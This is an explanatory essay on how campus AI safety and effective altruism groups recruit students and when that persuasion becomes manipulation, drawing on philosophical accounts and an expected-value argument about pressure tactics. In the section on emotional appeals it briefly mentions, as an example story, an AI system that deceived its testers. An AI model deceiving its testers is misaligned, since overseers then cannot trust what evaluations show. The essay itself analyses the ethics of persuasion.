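# Recruitment tactics and the ethics of persuasion in AI safety outreach

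## What AI safety outreach is and how it recruits students

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The harms range from misuse by criminals or states to a loss of human control over AI systems, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. AI safety outreach aims to inform people of these risks and recruit them to help reduce the risks. Much of it happens at universities, where students run clubs, reading courses and dinners with money and advice from national organisations.

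Many of the people who started this outreach came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. EA took shape about fifteen years ago, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and its members work on global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. They use the term "cause prioritisation" for comparing such problems to decide which to work on.

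AI rose in that comparison partly through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that a catastrophe that ended civilisation would prevent all of those future lives as well as end the present ones. Even a small cut in the chance of such a catastrophe would therefore do a great deal of good, and advanced AI is one of the few developments that might cause one. People who expect dangerous systems within a decade or two also have reason to worry about AI without longtermism, because those systems would threaten people already living. Not every effective altruist puts AI first. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety",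 and that global health has for years received much more money.

Campus effective altruism (EA) groups already had organisers, a budget for food and a course format that worked, and organisers who had come to think AI mattered most reused all of these for AI safety groups. They also argued that a club about AI alone would reach engineers and policy students who would never come to a meeting about effective charity. Someone who joins an AI safety club knows roughly what its organisers hope for, but someone who joins an EA group because of malaria charities may not know that the organisers would like her to end up working on AI.

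### One student's route

Ruth, an invented student, starts a computer science degree at a large American university in late August. At the activities fair, an older student behind a table asks her where she thinks AI is heading, and she leaves her email address. Student groups of every sort commonly run stalls like this. *Yale Effective Altruism*, a page on the website of Dwight Hall, Yale's centre for public service, describes the EA group's plans for regular tables in busy parts of campus, where trained volunteers would seek pledges to charity.

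A student might go to an interest meeting because there is dinner. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a student group at the University of Virginia, held such a meeting on 26 August 2026 and set a 6 September deadline for its introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy. The group says on its home page that the field needs more people "during this critical window".

An introductory fellowship is a course of weekly readings and discussions, usually run by students, that serves as the entry to a group. It is not a grant, as the name might suggest. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* describes the standard EA fellowship as eight weeks long, with one to two and a half hours of material and a discussion of one to one and a half hours each week. Each discussion has four to eight participants and a more experienced moderator. The total is 16 to 32 hours,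 more than most students give to a club they have just discovered. AI safety groups use much the same format with a different reading list.

Towards the end of term, Ruth's discussion leader invites her to coffee for a one-on-one, a private conversation between an organiser and a newcomer, often about the newcomer's career. Ruth talks about what she might do after her degree, and the organiser suggests people to meet and programmes to apply for. She can get more formal advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that offers free career advice with an emphasis on large-scale problems and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life.

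In the spring she goes to an EAGx, one of the regional conferences in CEA's programme, and later to EA Global, CEA's main conference series, which is more selective. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counted 3,238 people at EAGx and similar events in 2025 and 2,943 at EA Global.

The next step is a retreat, a residential event of two or more days that the organisers usually pay for. In AI safety, these are now often called workshops. Kairos, the main support organisation for AI safety student groups, expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about thirty people at each. Its staff consider these events the best way they know to get people who have already encountered AI safety "to finally make the pivot into full-time work".

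The last step is a paid role. Ruth might become a full-time organiser or win a research fellowship at an AI company. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, write that it is not uncommon for the strongest recruits to go from "vaguely interested student" to full-time hire in six to twelve months.

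Few people take every step, and most who stop at a stall go no further, but some take several. On the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the profile of Kairos co-founder Topaz lists more than three meetings with a local group, an EAGx, an EA Global, career coaching from 80,000 Hours and an online AI safety course.

Organisers often picture the route as a funnel, a series of stages with a count of how many people pass from each to the next. CEA's version for 2025 had about 58,000 people "exploring EA", 10,000 actively involved, 4,900 committing to impact and 2,700 in jobs that CEA classed as high-impact. The figures cover EA as a whole, and viewing three pages of a website is enough to count as exploring. The tiers count everyone active in a given year and do not follow one group of newcomers, so dividing the third number by the first does not give the chance that a curious student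 ends up committed. Li and colleagues do not claim that CEA's programmes caused the careers in the last tier.

### The organisations behind the groups

CEA runs the conferences and supports EA groups in universities and cities. Its support programme for organisers offers at least three meetings with a mentor, workshops and templates. The programme advertises "600+ organizers across 43 countries" without giving the period. To persuade people to become organisers, CEA cites 80,000 Hours, which in 2021 rated running a student or local group among the most valuable volunteer roles open to anyone. CEA refers organisers of AI safety groups to Kairos.

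Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, much of it in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

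Kairos started in mid-2024. Its Pathfinder fellowship pairs student organisers with experienced ones and pays for what their groups need, including computing power, visiting speakers and pizza, according to Topaz's list. Organisers who are graduate students can also ask to be paid for their time. Kairos runs SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with research mentors, and in 2026 it took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of residential workshops. Coefficient Giving has promised Kairos $50 million over two years, and Kairos thanks the funder's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. One donor therefore has a large say in the support that reaches Ruth's club, although the club belongs to students. This isn't improper, but few first-year students who visit the club's stall would guess it.

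BlueDot Impact teaches online courses in AI safety, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, offers students courses and other resources. The Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), a newer organization, supports campus EA groups but opposes using them as recruiting funnels. Its co-founder Reardon, formerly an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wants groups to let people form their own views on which problems matter, rather than act as "recruiting funnels for specific organizations or fields". He does not object to spending money on campus groups, and notes that consulting firms such as Bain and McKinsey court the same students with cocktail parties.

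### From 2021 to 2026

Campus outreach grew very fast in 2021 and 2022. *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 Update* reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) piloted a support programme with seven new university groups in 2021 and had thirty in the spring 2022 round. A later starter course drew 81 universities, and CEA accepted 56 of them into the full programme. The slides of *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a talk for prospective organisers, show 15 schools in spring 2021, 65 in autumn 2022 and, with a question mark, 200 in 2024. New funding encouraged hopes of further growth. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become the effective altruism movement's best-known donor, and his FTX Future Fund began making grants in early 2022.

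FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. According to AFP, EA's steady growth ended in 2022. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024.

The dates only partly support the idea that AI safety groups split from effective altruism (EA) to escape its damaged reputation after FTX collapsed in November 2022. EA Forum's *University groups*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a plan for an AI alignment group at Stanford from July 2022, four months before the collapse. By 2 December, the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT had done enough to publish an update. The general debate over separate groups came in 2023. Within three days that June, organisers posted a comparison of AI safety field-building with EA community building (the movement's term for recruiting, teaching and connecting members), advice on where a group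 should stand between "pure EA" and "pure AIS", and an account from Wisconsin of starting groups for single causes.

The support organisations then separated as well. In spring 2024, CEA advertised for a co-founder to spin off its work with AI safety groups, and Kairos appeared that summer. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that in July 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Kairos responsibility for funding AI safety student organisers.

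Both sides have since started growing again. CEA's tiers each grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10%. AI safety has grown faster, from a smaller base. Pathfinder went from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round of 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to take well over 500 people. Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities in July 2026, and are now looking for students to start groups at the rest with Kairos's money.

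These numbers can't be added together to count students, because one student can be an organiser, an applicant and a workshop guest in the same year. Kairos also notes that many of the new applications are weaker. Its firmest figure is that about 80 people took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Kairos calls the count conservative and believes it can take credit for a large share of the jobs, though it had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part.

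Current recruitment has an urgent tone. *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, a call for campus organisers published in summer 2026 on Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, opens its case with "The AGI clock is ticking" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Alexander writes that the effective altruism (EA) movement now has plenty of money from people who grew rich in AI but lacks people to put it to use. He also tells hosts to limit any recruitment pitch to five minutes. The blog's autumn list had 79 meetups at universities in 15 countries, many with free pizza.

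Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start doing useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, citing people who leave university or well-paid jobs to enter the field. Kairos took this as a reason to invest more in students, but the estimate does not show whether those who left chose well.

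### The objections

Public criticism grew sharper in 2026. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an article in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, accused EA organisations of paying recent graduates to pose as students and convert undergraduates. The article is openly hostile and puts the worst interpretation on a job advertisement, but its complaint about paying people to persuade eighteen-year-olds overlaps with what some organisers and former members had been writing more calmly for years. They raised five main objections.

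- Organisers who tell students that the next few years will decide everything leave them little time to check the claim before they rearrange a degree or a career around it.
- Free dinners, travel and retreats can win attendance and a sense of obligation that the arguments would not have won alone.
- Selective programmes and access to admired people turn agreement into a mark of being clever or serious, and make doubt socially expensive.
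- A group that judges itself by its number of highly engaged EAs (people who let EA ideas guide their main life choices) or of career changes has a reason to prefer conversion to careful thought.
- Introductory courses may present the case for AI risk at its strongest and the replies to it thinly, so that students believe they have weighed a question when they have mostly heard one side.

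## When persuasion becomes manipulation

Most of these complaints are essentially accusations of manipulation. The accusation is serious, partly because many ethicists, especially in medicine, think consent gained by manipulation is invalid. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, under which people can't reasonably be expected to refuse. They disagree about which kinds of influence in between count as manipulation.

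The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to convince her with reasons and does not want to use force. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, convince her that her friends will scorn her if she refuses, or heighten some fear she has about her own plan. Most people would call all of these tactics manipulation, though they work quite differently. Philosophers have tried to explain what they have in common in terms of bypassing reasoning, trickery or pressure.

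### Getting round a person's reasoning

Hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as people imagine them, are the plainest examples of influence that bypasses reason, though both probably work much less well than their reputation suggests. If only influence this extreme counted as manipulation, Irving would not be manipulating Tonya, because she goes on thinking throughout. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Their definition covers a surgeon who tells a patient about a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate because she knows the first wording makes people more likely to agree. Radim Belohrad thinks the manipulator hides his intention. That would cover an organiser who invites Ruth for coffee, supposedly to hear about her plans, when he has already decided which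 field she should enter.

Open nagging is a hard case for both versions. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening hides neither her method nor her aim, yet we still call it manipulation. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as visible. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad. A candidate who dresses up for an interview would count as a manipulator, since his suit tells an employer almost nothing about how he usually behaves.

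Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, questions the closest thing to a dominant view, that manipulation bypasses reason. He later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which can happen even when the target reasons well. Suppose an organiser knows of a factually correct point against an argument for AI risk, thinks it would mislead beginners, and leaves it off the reading list. The students may reason faultlessly from what they read, but the organiser has controlled which conclusions they could reach. The difficulty with this view is deciding which reasons count. An organiser who thinks Ruth has an overwhelming moral reason to work on AI may think he is tracking reasons when he uses her guilt to persuade her.

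### Trickery

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, for example by lying or by stirring up far more fear than the facts support.

Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, tests definitions on pairs of similar cases. In one, a father thinks his daughter should save her money instead of going to Brazil, and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In the other, the daughter has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong and she should return it. She feels guilty and returns it. Barnhill counts only the Brazil case as manipulation,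 because there the father causes guilt that he himself thinks is excessive.

Suppose an organiser sincerely but mistakenly believes that students have about three years to affect how AI turns out, and he frightens a student by telling her so. On Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation depends on what response the influencer thinks is fitting, so the organiser has not manipulated her. On Jason Hanna's view, it depends on what response really is fitting, so he may have. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's approach influencer-centered and treats it as the most significant of recent efforts to clarify the concept. The disagreement matters for AI safety outreach because many organisers have rearranged their own lives around what they tell students and are plainly sincere.

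By the standards of two other philosophers, however, the organiser could be right to believe in the danger and still manipulate Ruth, if he used whatever method worked. Michael Klenk thinks a manipulator is someone who influences others without caring whether his method shows them reasons. Marcia Baron thinks a person manipulates if he aims to get his way and is reckless about how, even if he is unaware of this.

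### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it and could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. They call cases like this, which fall between persuasion and coercion, manipulation. A student might be in much the same position if her organiser is also her friend and her referee for a summer fellowship. The pressure can work without deception, since the organiser may truly be disappointed if she says no.

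Barnhill describes a case that poses a difficulty for the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Two shoppers grab the same ten-dollar coat, and one glares and tells the other to let go or be sorry. The other does not expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill does not call this manipulation, although it is pressure short of coercion, because the first shopper overpowers the second's will. Many defenders of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation works by pressure, so they can accept that some works by trickery.

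Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) tries to join the two accounts, since each captures only some of the clear cases. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their better judgement. A student makes a mistake in action if she thinks she should finish her degree but agrees to leave because she can't face disappointing the others at the table, and a mistake in belief if she accepts an invented statistic. But pressure may not always work this way. Faden's patient may sensibly decide that a good relationship with his doctor is worth taking a pill he doubts he needs.

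Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any strict definition will cover everything we call manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill has since suggested that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted a complaint of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem. That is a sensible way to assess a recruitment dinner or retreat.

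### Why being right is not enough

Organisers can manipulate recruits even if they are right about AI. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. The medicine greatly reduces his risk of another heart attack, but she has still manipulated him. Few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

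Claudia Mills argues that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and a bad reason may move someone just as well as a good one. If an organiser wins Ruth over to the right view by flattering her intelligence, the same flattery could have won her over to a mistaken one. She is right by luck, and badly placed to revise her view if the evidence changes. Massimo Renzo adds that even a manipulator who wants the target to reach her own goals does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue them.

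Manipulation may still be justified on balance. Few people would blame an interrogator who manipulated a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. A common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can defeat or outweigh. Some organisers think the danger from AI does so.

Some philosophers are less critical of manipulation in general. Cohen counts soothing an insecure person to make a conversation go better as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. But soothing someone in conversation does her very little harm, whereas a career change may take years of her life. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves people to make their own choices, and that courtship often involves it and may even need it. Courtship is a closer comparison to a career change, since it too can change a life. One reply to Buss is that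 false information and pressure make people worse at achieving their chosen aims, even though they still make their own choices.

An appeal to feeling need not be manipulative. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail to make the listener sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this non-rational counselling. Similarly, an organiser may tell a vivid story about an AI system that deceived its testers, if the story is a fair example. An organiser who picks the one alarming episode from a hundred dull ones is drawing attention to the wrong thing.

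Warmth is similar. Barnhill compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house with a bakery that puts fresh cookies in its window. She counts only the homeowner as a manipulator, because the smell is a good reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house. Likewise, an organiser's friendliness gives Ruth a good reason to come back next week but no reason to think that AI could end human civilisation.

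### Three tests

Organisers can examine their own methods before settling the definition of manipulation. They can ask three questions, each based on something that one of the accounts gets right.

One test, based on the idea of hidden influence, is **openness**, or whether the method would still work if the student knew both its purpose and its technique. A fair but frightening example would still work, but a coffee with a secret agenda probably wouldn't.

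**Is it easy to leave?** This question comes from the pressure account. People who leave may lose money or friends, or feel embarrassed. Leaving can also take effort if organisers make it needlessly hard to withdraw, a tactic that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses as "sludge".

It helps to ask whether a recruitment method would work just as well if the case for AI risk were weak, a test that draws on Gorin and Klenk. Asking whether the recruiter would still use the method is less useful, because an honest organiser who learned that AI was harmless would stop recruiting. A fair summary of the research would have to change if the findings did, while a countdown clock on a poster could stay the same.

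A recruitment method that fails a test deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily manipulative. Offering pizza at meetings fails the evidence test because it would also attract students to a chess club, yet few people object to it. A failure matters more when the method is meant to change what a student believes or commits to.

| Case | Works if she knows? | Is leaving cheap? | Would it serve a weak case? | What the answer turns on |
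|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free dinner | Yes, the pizza is in plain view | Yes, unless repeated hospitality makes her feel in debt | Yes | Whether the dinner wins her attendance or her agreement |
| Scripted pitch | Yes, if it gives real reasons; perhaps not, if it must seem spontaneous | Yes at a stall, less so alone with an organiser | Yes, if the script leaves no room for objections | Whether the organiser can depart from the script to answer her |
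| Unannounced notes on a conversation | Probably not; she would speak more carefully | She can leave, but the notes remain | Yes, if they record which arguments move her | Whether the organiser tells her and lets her see them |
| Deadline | Yes if real, no if invented | Yes, if she can apply again next term | An invented one would | Whether the date has a reason behind it |
| Remote retreat | Yes, if the invitation is frank about the purpose | No, if she has no transport | Yes, company and isolation can strengthen any message | Whether she can get home on the first night |
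| Private career talk | Only if she knows what the adviser stands to gain | Usually, though a friend or mentor is harder to refuse | Yes, if every talk ends in the same advice | Whether the adviser ever recommends something else |

The accounts sometimes disagree about these cases. With dinners, they disagree about whether manipulation requires a conscious intention. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously. If Manne is right, a generous organiser could manipulate students in the same way without knowing it. Philosophers who require a conscious intention would deny this.

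A scripted pitch can be at fault even if every statement in it is true. Barnhill borrows two examples from Robert Goodin. In one, a politician confuses her listeners with acronyms, then relieves their confusion with a single alarming chart. In the other, Americans renamed the War Department the Department of Defense. The new name implied a threat without asserting one, so people could accept the threat without examining it. The Virginia AI security group's appeal for people "during this critical window" has a little of this quality, because a student can wonder whether she is needed without asking how anyone knows that there is a window.

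The same group closed its fellowship applications on 6 September, and the accounts of manipulation disagree about this deadline in a different way. The organisers tricked nobody by setting it, since a course that starts in September needs a closing date. Someone who thinks of manipulation as pressure might still worry if organisers used the date to hurry a hesitant student. The worry is much greater for a decision to leave university than for an eight-week course.

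Whether keeping notes on someone is manipulative depends on what the notes are for. Hidden-influence theorists would object if an organiser recorded Ruth's doubts so that a colleague could work on them later. Someone who thinks of manipulation as trickery might not, as long as the colleague's arguments were good. Neither would have much reason to object if the organiser only wrote down that she likes biology.

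Mills would probably not call a remote retreat manipulative just because it is remote, since she reserves the word for influence on a person's mind. Faden, Beauchamp and King also recognise manipulation that works by changing the person's surroundings. All four could agree that a student without a car deserves to know in advance how she can leave.

Career advice is the most difficult case, because the adviser may have interests of their own. hbesceli (2026), who managed the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, writes in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that he judged groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful roles. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it gave organisers a strong incentive to push members towards careers he would recognise as impactful, whether or not those careers suited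 them. He compares the organisers to a university careers counsellor whose job depends on students entering particular professions.

He admits that he can't tell how much effect this had. A commenter from the local group EA Lund replied that it had not focused on career changes, whatever might bring in more money. An organiser with such an incentive may sincerely believe his advice, and on Noggle's 1996 account he would then not be manipulating anyone. On Belohrad's account, it would matter whether he hid his aim. Either way, a student deciding how much to trust the advice would want to know about the funding.

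### Is all communication persuasion?

hbesceli wants EA to inform people about itself, including its faults, and not to persuade them. Félix Dorn, a communications professional, disagreed in a comment under hbesceli's post. He sees no point in giving newcomers the full picture at the start, because at that stage they only want to know whether EA can help them have an impact. Simplifying the message is a condition of being heard at all, and so, usually, are persuasion techniques such as social proof (showing people that others have already joined). He also dislikes the word "persuasive", since on his view good communication offers people something of value and lets them decide whether to take it.

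Much of this is right. Any short message, such as a poster, has to leave things out. Nobody can present a choice without framing it. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or death first. And if everything short of pure rational argument were wrong, it would be wrong for organisers to smile at people who visit their stall.

Even if some influence is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that every technique is fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences designed to improve people's choices, with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for his interview.

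Dorn's argument is also mostly about getting attention. It is a good defence of a simple poster but a much weaker defence of a simple career talk, where the student is already listening and the organiser has an hour. Social proof needs the same care. It is relevant to Ruth that several researchers examined the argument independently and changed jobs, whereas forty sign-ups at the same pizza night mostly reflect how well the event went.

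Tristan Katz, another commenter, defended recruitment more directly. He argued that science teachers explain how cells work and how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and may encourage students to become climate scientists, while still teaching them to question things. He saw no problem with EA steering people towards AI safety careers in the same way. Euan McLean asked whether anyone should be as confident in EA's answers as a teacher is about cells. Katz agreed that they shouldn't, and suggested economics or conservation biology as a better comparison. A third commenter, Arepo, thought even that comparison too generous, since economists themselves vigorously dispute the classic arguments about AI catastrophe.

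Katz's comparison works best where the evidence is settled. A biology teacher can leave out doubts about cell theory without misleading anyone, because there are hardly any. The case for AI risk is contested among informed people, so an organiser who leaves out the doubts gives students a false idea of how settled it is, even if everything the organiser says is true.

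## Whether the stakes of AI catastrophe justify harder recruiting

An organiser can agree that manipulation is usually wrong and still think that AI justifies an exception. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking (2022) recalls an organiser who admitted they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. Organisers rarely set out this reasoning in full, but it goes roughly as follows.

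1. Advanced AI might kill everyone, so even a small cut in the risk is worth a great deal.
2. The decisions that matter will come within a few years.
3. Few people are able to do the work, and each extra one lowers the risk a little.
4. Pressure brings in more of these people than gentler recruiting would.
5. The costs of pressure are small by comparison.

Therefore, groups should put pressure on students.

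Many people in the field accept the claims about risk and time. Hawking, who is critical of hard recruiting, also accepts much of the claim about scarce people. Hawking thinks one person who works on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who find the subject important but won't change careers for it.

Pressure could easily produce more applicants without producing more of the people the field lacks. SPAR, Kairos's mentoring programme, gets far more applicants than it can take, but many of the newer applications are weaker, so the shortage is mostly of strong candidates. Hawking makes a similar point about EA in general, where jobs attracted far more applicants than needed while leaders still complained of gaps. Those leaders put experts in government and policy first on their list and technical AI skills sixth.

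### An example with numbers

Whether the costs of pressure are small can be tested with an expected value calculation, which multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results. The figures below are invented. Suppose that a campus group gains 10 units of benefit by switching from honest recruiting to harder tactics, where a unit is some fixed cut in the risk from AI. If the tactics become public, the field loses 300 units, because students stay away and officials stop listening to its warnings. If p is the chance of exposure, then:

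expected gain = 10 − 300p

If harder recruiting gains a group 10 units but exposure would lose it 300, the group breaks even on average when the chance of exposure is about 3.3%. At 2% it comes out 4 units ahead on average, and at 5% it comes out 5 units behind. A 1% chance of exposure each year adds up to 3.9% over four years, which is too much if the 10 units take four years to earn.

Higher stakes would not make the tactics easier to defend, because they increase the gain from a good recruit and the loss from a scandal in the same proportion. A good recruit matters because she lowers the risk from AI, and a scandal matters because it leaves the field less able to lower that risk. If AI matters a million times more than the example assumes, the gain becomes 10 million and the loss 300 million, and the group still breaks even at 3.3%.

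Raising the stakes does reduce the relative weight of harms that have nothing to do with AI, such as harm to the students themselves. Suppose that pressure also does 5 units of harm to students through stress and regretted careers. The break-even chance is then 5/300, or 1.7%. If the stakes are a hundred times higher and the harm to students stays the same, it rises to 995/30,000, or 3.32%. Higher stakes push the threshold closer to 3.33% but never past it. On these assumptions, an organiser can use the stakes to discount the harm she does to Ruth, which many people will find disturbing, but not the damage a scandal would do to the field.

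Nobody knows the real ratio of gain to damage. If exposure did only 50 units of damage, the tactics would be worth using up to a 20% chance of exposure. Organisers can reasonably disagree about the ratio, but comparing their estimates of extinction risk won't settle the disagreement.

A group may also misjudge the damage because other people bear most of it. If thirty groups shared the 300 units of damage equally, each would lose 10. A group that counted only its own loss would then think harder tactics worthwhile unless exposure was certain.

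The damage could reach well beyond campus groups. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. Supporters of faster AI development call his exit part of a coordinated plot, promoted by some effective altruists, to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. If they could show that student groups manipulated recruits, they would have much better reason to distrust people like Coxon, who had no part in the manipulation.

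### Reasons not to act on the calculation

The example treats manipulation as a harm to weigh against benefits. Some people reject this approach because they believe in side constraints, which are limits on how one may treat others even when crossing them would do more good. On this view, an organiser may not deceive Ruth even if doing so would bring ten good researchers into the field. Many who accept side constraints think these limits give way in extreme cases, such as that of the interrogator and the terrorist's bomb. A defender of hard recruiting can argue that extinction is a more extreme case than any bomb.

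But the interrogator knows that there is a bomb, holds someone who knows where it is, and has run out of honest methods. The organiser doesn't know that AI will cause a catastrophe or that Ruth in particular would help prevent one. She still has honest ways to recruit, and Ruth has done nothing wrong.

Someone who rejects side constraints may still have reason to follow strict rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, argues for this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thinks people evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group when they are really benefiting themselves. A man who wants to rule his tribe feels that the tribe would be better off with him in charge. He would probably feel this whether or not it was true, so the feeling is weak evidence. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that people not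 cheat to seize power, even when doing so would help the tribe. He still judges actions by their consequences, and he thinks people with unreliable judgement get better consequences by keeping to the rules.

The same doubt applies to an organiser who concludes that humanity needs Ruth to be a little more frightened. When Ruth commits, the organiser gets thanks, status and perhaps funding. In the example, she gains 4 units if the chance of exposure is 2% and loses 2 if it is 4%. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and she has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

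Yudkowsky's argument applies only partly to recruiting, because his examples are murder and the seizure of power, which are much worse than overselling a career. The argument also depends on which way people are biased. He imagines creatures who overestimate how much their self-interested acts harm others. They need the opposite rule, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. A shy organiser may be a little like them and never invite a student who would have been glad to come. She could follow a rule against lying without harm, but a rule against ever approaching people would hurt her.

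In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), then a funder of CEA, makes a related argument about EA as a whole. He argues that anyone who maximises one thing puts everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good they do, yet they can't define or measure it and disagree widely about what it is. Karnofsky asks whether utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall) recommends honesty when honesty would persuade fewer people, or recommends that people "say whatever it takes". He thinks the answer is unclear at best.

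Karnofsky imagines that 80% of the utilitarians in effective altruism decide their theory supports honesty and 20% decide that it doesn't. He expects the community would then be noticeably dishonest. It might also get worse, because honesty works better where most people are honest, so the 80% might have reason to reconsider. Recruiting has the same problem, since a student who has met one evasive organiser will probably be warier of the next, even a frank one.

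A clever maximiser could reply that she would take all this into account and be honest because honesty serves her goal. Karnofsky partly agrees, but he doubts that anyone can make that case convincingly enough to hold a whole community to it. He adds that encouraging others to adopt a goal can make it harder to achieve. A funder who wants as many good researchers as possible could therefore be unwise to tell organisers to recruit as many as they can.

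He thought at the time that EA mostly avoided these problems because its members were reasonable people with ordinary values. FTX collapsed two months later, and he has since said he would make this part of the post less reassuring. One commenter argued instead that effective altruists face more pressure towards moderation than towards extremes, because they want to be liked and to live normal lives.

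Harder tactics can also fail without any scandal, if Hawking is right that pressure repels sceptics. If the sceptics who stay away would have been worth 4 units, the break-even chance of exposure falls from 3.3% to 2%. If they would have been worth more than 10, the tactics do more harm than good even if nobody finds out. Hawking expects this loss to be especially serious in AI safety, because a few researchers do most of the valuable work and, in Hawking's view, they are unusually careful thinkers. This is plausible, but Hawking has no count of the people who stayed away or measure of how good they were.

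### The cost of holding back

Cautious recruiting also has drawbacks. One commenter on Hawking's post did not want EA to give up useful ways of bringing people together for fear of "a few sarcastic teenagers". Another, who shared many of Hawking's worries, accepted that even the best approach will put some people off. CEA, as quoted by hbesceli, argues more generally that people who take up EA ideas do good through their careers and donations, so a group that grows more slowly than it could forgoes some of that good. hbesceli replies that this argument holds only if newcomers are applying the ideas for themselves, and that anyone whose aim is to fill AI safety jobs should recruit for AI safety openly.

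The example already includes missed growth, as the 10 units a group forgoes by recruiting honestly. Organisers may overestimate that figure if they compare pressure with doing nothing extra. Suppose a group could gain 8 of those units by running more courses and answering emails faster. Pressure would then add only 2 units, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.7%. Coefficient Giving's promise to Kairos makes alternatives like these easier to afford.

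Growth also compounds, because some recruits become organisers and bring in others, which is a good argument for starting early. But new organisers tend to copy the methods that worked on them, so high-pressure tactics spread too, and every group that adopts them adds to the chance that they will be exposed.

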